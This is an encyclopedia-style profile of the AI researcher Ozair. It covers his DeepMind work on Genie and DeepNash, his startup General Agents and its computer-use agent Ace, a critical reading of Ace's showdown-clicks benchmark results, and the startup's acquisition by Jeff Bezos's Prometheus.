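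The codes also matched the games. Without being given the number of outcomes in advance, the model learned to use 21 in backgammon, the number of distinct rolls of two dice (six doubles and 15 mixed pairs), and only one in Go.

### DeepNash and Gemini

Ozair also co-wrote *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which has more than 30 authors and introduced DeepNash. Stratego is a board game in which players can't see the identity of each other's pieces. DeepNash reached human expert level by playing against itself, without a world model or search.

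Ozair is one of more than a thousand contributors to *Gemini* (2023), the first report on Google's Gemini models. His role in either project is not documented.

### Genie

His role in *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) is clearer because the paper lists what each of its 25 authors did. Ozair's entry is "technical advice", and he appears among 13 "partial contributors and advisors", separately from the nine core contributors. The list credits the concept to Ashley Edwards, Jack Parker-Holder and Tim Rocktäschel.

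Genie turns a single picture, such as a photograph or a child's sketch, into a scene that a person can play like a video game. World models like this normally learn from video paired with a record of the buttons the player pressed. Videos on the internet rarely include that record, so Genie has to infer the actions.

Genie does this with a VQ-VAE and a method similar to the one in Ozair's 2021 paper. An encoder looks at the past frames and the next one, and picks one of eight codes. A decoder then predicts the next frame from the past frames and that code. Eight codes are too few to describe a picture, so they are best used to record the most important change, such as the character jumping or moving right. In the 2021 paper the program's action was known and the code captured the environment's response, whereas in Genie the code stands in for the unknown action.

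After training, the player, rather than the encoder, chooses a code for each frame. The player doesn't know at first what any of the eight codes will do, but each has a consistent effect across scenes, so the player can learn them like the buttons on a new controller.

Two other networks produce the pictures. A tokenizer compresses video into codes from a list of 1,024, and a dynamics model predicts the codes for the next frame from the earlier frames and the chosen action. The dynamics model has 10.1 billion of Genie's 10.7 billion weights.

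Bruce and colleagues started with 55 million 16-second clips of two-dimensional platform games and filtered them down to 6.8 million, about 30,000 hours. They also trained a smaller model on videos of robot arms, with the action records removed, and it learned consistent codes for movements such as up, down and left.

To measure how much control the codes gave, they generated each video twice, once with the inferred actions and once with random ones, and compared both with the original. A larger difference in accuracy meant that the actions mattered more. On the game videos, the difference was 1.91 when they inferred actions from raw pixels and 1.33 when they used the tokenizer's compressed frames, which had probably lost some information about movement.

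They also tested whether the inferred actions could help train an agent. Genie's encoder labelled videos of expert play in CoinRun, a platform game it had almost certainly never seen, and an agent learned to predict those labels. With as few as 200 examples of real button presses to translate the labels into actions, the agent did as well as one trained by behaviour cloning, which means learning to copy the experts' recorded actions.

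Genie was still far from a usable game. It ran at about one frame per second and had a memory of only 16 frames, or 1.6 seconds of video at its training speed, so scenes could change inconsistently. It also sometimes generated unrealistic events. According to *From Masks to Worlds* (2025), Genie 2 added larger, roughly three-dimensional scenes, and Genie 3 added real-time worlds that run at 24 frames per second and stay coherent for minutes.

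### The move to Tesla

The Genie paper lists Ozair at Google DeepMind in February 2024, but researchers often list the employer where they did the work, so he may already have left. Happenstance describes his time at Tesla as a brief research role connected with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. It is unclear when he worked there, what his title was and what he worked on. He then founded General Agents, which built the computer-use agent Ace.

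## General Agents, the Ace computer agent and the sale to Prometheus

Ozair founded General Agents in 2024, according to the November 2025 PYMNTS report *Jeff Bezos' AI Startup Acquires Computer Agent Maker General Agents*. In April 2025, the company released Ace, a computer-use agent that carries out a user's request by reading the screen and using the mouse and keyboard.

Later reports name William Guss, a former OpenAI researcher, as co-founder. Ozair called himself "the founder and CEO" when he introduced himself online, and PYMNTS names only Ozair as founder. It is unclear how the two divided the work, but Guss helped publicise Ace. Autark's *General Agents*, an article from the week of the launch, links to his X post about Ace.

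General Agents said its mission was to "liberate humanity from digital labor". On its website, the company argued that many routine tasks, such as filling in forms, copying information between programs and sending reports, take very little thought, and that people were still doing many tedious jobs that AI could already do. In the company's demonstrations, Ace edited videos, copied data between applications and booked places to stay. The company released Ace as a research preview, warning that it still made mistakes, and offered its underlying models to selected partners.

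### How Ace learned

The best account of Ace's training is a short answer Ozair gave in huerne's thread *Ace* on the discussion site Hacker News. A user whose company had custom Java applications for finance asked whether Ace could learn software it had never seen. Ozair replied that Ace was "uniquely designed to support that". Training staff recorded their screens and their mouse and keyboard actions, and General Agents turned the recordings into data for behaviour cloning. He said it was "quite easy" to build custom agents for lesser-known software this way, but he didn't say how many recordings a new program would need.

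Suppose a member of staff records herself saving a document as a PDF. She opens the File menu, picks Export, types a name and clicks Save. The recording yields four training examples, each pairing what was on the screen with what she did next. Training adjusts the model's weights to make her actual choice more probable each time. In the standard form of behaviour cloning, this means maximising

Σ log π(a | s, g)

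where s is the screen, g is the instruction ("save this as a PDF"), a is the action she took, and π is the probability the model gives to that action. The sum runs over every recorded step. (Ozair didn't give Ace's exact objective.) To use the trained model, the software shows it the current screen, performs the action it predicts, and then shows it the new screen.

SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos' Project Prometheus reportedly acquires AI startup General Agents* (2025) cites a company job posting that described Ace's models as "video-language-action" (VLA) models, which take in images and a written instruction and produce actions. Researchers mainly use such models to control robots, but Ace's models produced clicks and keystrokes.

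The advantage of recording staff at work is that Ace's recordings included their actions, whereas Genie had to infer the actions in its videos. But somebody has to perform every task. General Agents put the total at over a million tasks, which would come to about 17,000 hours if each took a minute. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* (2026) describes a later computer-use model trained on material from the internet, whose developers had 11 million hours of computer video in storage, more than 600 times as much. The one-minute figure is only a guess, and an hour of random screen video may teach a model far less than an hour of purposeful work. Still, paying staff to record 11 million hours would be very expensive.

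Another Hacker News user, gkolli, asked whether Ace would find the most efficient way to do a task, given that the people it learned from probably took unnecessary steps. Ozair didn't reply. Plain behaviour cloning trains a model to do what people did, so it doesn't favour shortcuts that they rarely used. It can also leave a model poorly prepared for its own mistakes, because skilled staff seldom reach the screens that follow a bad mistake.

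### The showdown-clicks test

General Agents released its own test, showdown-clicks, and described it on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data. The full test has 5,679 left clicks that people made while doing tasks on a Mac in late 2024. The company made 557 of them public in March 2025. Each example has a screenshot, a short instruction, and a rectangle that the model must click inside to pass.

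Most of the instructions name the thing to click, as in "click on copy icon", though a few are less direct, such as "refresh the screen". One copy icon is 18 by 19 pixels on a 1,280 by 800 screen, about a three-thousandth of the screen's area. Other targets are much easier to hit, including a strip more than 1,000 pixels wide.

| Model | Correct clicks | Time per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| ace-control-medium | 77.56% | 533 ms |
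| ace-control-small | 72.89% | 324 ms |
| Operator (OpenAI) | 64.27% | 6,385 ms |
| Molmo-72B | 54.76% | 6,599 ms |
| UI-TARS-72B | 54.40% | 1,977 ms |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (thinking) | 53.68% | 9,656 ms |
| OmniParser V2 with GPT-4o | 51.71% | 12,642 ms |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 33.39% | 3,069 ms |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 24.78% | 3,790 ms |
| GPT-4o | 5.21% | 2,500 ms |

The larger Ace model got 432 of the 557 clicks right, and OpenAI's agent Operator got 358. The margins of error are about four percentage points either way, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

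On its own, GPT-4o almost never hit the target, but it got more than half the clicks right with OmniParser, a tool that finds and labels the items on a screen so that the model can pick one. GPT-4o apparently understood many of the instructions but couldn't give the exact position to click. Ace's training data would have taught precise clicking directly.

General Agents built the test, though, and chose the recordings, the wording and the competitors. The examples came from recordings of people using computers. Ace learned from the same general kind of data, which may have given it an advantage over models trained mostly on other data. Outsiders could run the public examples on rival models, but they needed access to the ace-control models to check the winning scores.

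The speed figures need more caution. Operator took about twelve times as long per click as the larger Ace model, so ten predictions would take 64 seconds instead of five. But General Agents ran Ace on its own service and reached Operator through OpenAI's, and it warned that times vary a lot with provider, demand, hardware and location. Differences between the models may also explain some of the gap. The version of Claude in the table, for example, writes out its reasoning before it acts. Gkolli guessed that Ace was simply a smaller model, but Ozair did not answer that either.

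### From clicks to finished tasks

A score of 77.56% on single clicks doesn't mean that Ace could finish 77.56% of tasks. If a task takes ten clicks, each with that chance of being right, and one miss ruins everything, the chance of success is

0.7756¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. On the same assumptions the smaller Ace model would succeed about 4% of the time and Operator about 1%. To finish nine such tasks in ten, an agent would need to get about 99% of its clicks right.

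Real agents can do better than this because many mistakes are harmless. If a click lands on an empty part of the window, the agent can see that the screen hasn't changed and try again. If it always notices a miss and gets one more try with the same chance of success, each step succeeds about 95% of the time, and ten steps in a row about 60% of the time. Those figures are probably too high, since a model that mistakes one icon for another is likely to do so again. Some mistakes, such as sending an unfinished email, also can't be undone.

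The 8% figure leaves out other difficulties. In Showdown-clicks, the model is told what to click, but an agent doing a whole task has to work that out for itself, and may also have to type, scroll and recognise when it has finished. The calculation shows how quickly small errors compound, but it can't be used to estimate how often Ace completed its tasks.

OpenAI tested the model behind Operator on whole tasks, such as downloading a course's remaining lecture slides into an open folder without changing the file names. A Hacker News user, timabdulla, asked how Ace did on WebVoyager, WebArena and OSWorld, three widely used tests of this kind, and got no answer. General Agents described showdown as a suite of offline and online benchmarks, but showdown-clicks is offline, so the model never has to respond to the result of its click.

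### Objections to Ace

Several Hacker News commenters were impressed, mostly by the speed. Others laughed at a recruitment demonstration, and one wondered whether it was satire, joking that a boss would love to be texted the names of random people from LinkedIn.

The most detailed criticism came from a user called joshstrange, who objected to the example of booking a trip. When booking somewhere to stay, joshstrange reads through dozens of listings and weighs location, price, cleaning fees and amenities. In this view, an agent that searches and clicks the first result has done only the easy part. Someone using the agent would also have to watch it for stupid mistakes, and the harm from a bad booking could far outweigh the few minutes saved.

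This objection is serious when Ace is used for purchases, but much weaker when it copies figures from one program into another, which takes little judgment and where mistakes are often easy to fix. Joshstrange also disliked the company's promise that Ace would become more capable as training resources grew, and argued that retraining a language model is slow and expensive compared with fixing ordinary software. Ozair did not respond to either point. His only two comments in the thread were his introduction and the answer about training.

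The broader argument about reliability continued after the launch. In *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, Andrej Karpathy (2025) said that a demonstration that works 90% of the time has reached only "the first nine", and that each further nine, such as 99% or 99.9%, takes the same amount of work. He said his team at Tesla got through perhaps two or three nines in five years. If any error is fatal to a ten-step task, the chance of success is 35% when each step is 90% reliable, 90% at 99% reliability, and 99% at 99.9%.

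In the same interview, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quoted at length, Karpathy said that agents "just don't work" and listed computer use among the things they couldn't do. Willison pointed out that Karpathy was using a demanding definition of an agent, something like an employee or intern. Ace would not need to meet that standard for form-filling and copying. According to the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Karpathy changed his mind within two months and began calling agents "alien tools" that were "rocking the profession". Wiblin was less convinced, and said in 2026 that models still struggled with complex real-world tasks. Later that year Willison highlighted a guide in which Ethan Mollick said agents could do many hours of human work in one go.

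### The sale

Prometheus, then called Project Prometheus, bought General Agents in June 2025, about two months after Ace came out. SiliconANGLE and Çıtak (2025), in *Jeff Bezos's AI just bought an agent that can control your PC*, both give this date, but neither gives a price. According to SiliconANGLE, the deal closed soon after Ozair attended an AI event hosted by Vik Bajaj, who runs Prometheus with Bezos. Prometheus hired a "handful" of General Agents staff, including both founders.

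The sale became public only in late November 2025, about a week after the New York Times revealed that Prometheus existed. SiliconANGLE, Çıtak and PYMNTS all credit the news to Wired, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent reports would be. PYMNTS says the original report cited corporate filings. Glover (2026), in *Inside Project Prometheus*, dates the purchase to November 2025, but that is probably when the news came out.

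It is unclear why Prometheus wanted the company. SiliconANGLE suggested that Prometheus was interested in the VLA design, since it reportedly planned to build AI for manufacturing and would probably work on industrial robots. Glover described the technology as directly applicable to robotics. Both relied on early reports about Prometheus, which had not yet publicly explained its plans.

### What Prometheus has said since

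Bezos and Bajaj described Prometheus rather differently in interviews in June 2026, when they announced that they had raised $12 billion at a valuation of $41 billion. The aim is to build an "artificial general engineer", a set of AI tools to help engineers get from an idea to a manufactured product much faster. Axios' *Prometheus, Jeff Bezos' AI startup, is now worth $41 billion* reports that the company isn't about robotics or automating factories, although Bezos acknowledged that customers could use it to design robots and factories.

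Bezos gave the example of a jet engine. He said that asking a manufacturer for the same engine with 10% more thrust could start a ten-year programme because the work is so complex, and that he wanted to make the cycle at least ten times faster. *Jeff Bezos raises $12B for AI that builds things* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that he talked about replacing 100 engineers working for ten years with ten engineers working for one. That would cut the time tenfold and the labour a hundredfold, from 1,000 years of engineers' time to ten.

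Bezos and Bajaj nevertheless told Axios that success would mean more human engineers, because cheaper design would lead people to invent and build more things. By Bezos's numbers, that would require more than a hundred times as many projects. They offered no evidence of demand on that scale.

There is no internet-sized collection of manufacturing data to train on. Bajaj told Hoffman that Prometheus creates most of its data itself, and Bezos said that some of the data comes from working with companies that are improving their processes. They wouldn't name those companies or give details of a first product. Hoffman notes that critics could see the venture as Bezos using his reputation to attract money from investors afraid of missing out on AI.

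Ace could plausibly fit into this plan, though this is speculation. Engineers do much of their work in design and simulation programs, and an agent that had learned these programs from recordings might operate them. PYMNTS reported in November 2025 that Prometheus's plans for Ace were unknown, and Axios's and Hoffman's accounts of the June interviews mention neither Ace nor General Agents. Glover also reports that Prometheus is developing world models to simulate physical processes, such as airflow around a wing. Ozair worked on world models at DeepMind, but it is not known whether he does so at Prometheus.

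### Ozair's present role and public views

PYMNTS reported in November 2025 that Ozair had joined Prometheus, which had about 150 employees by June 2026. His title and duties there are unclear, as is whether he was still with the company in late 2026.

Ozair's views on AGI timelines, the effects of automation and AI safety are also hard to find. The claim on General Agents' website that AI could already do much tedious office work was a company statement, made while he was chief executive. His Hacker News comments were about the product, and the only substantial opinion he gave in them was that recorded demonstrations made it easy to teach Ace unfamiliar software.
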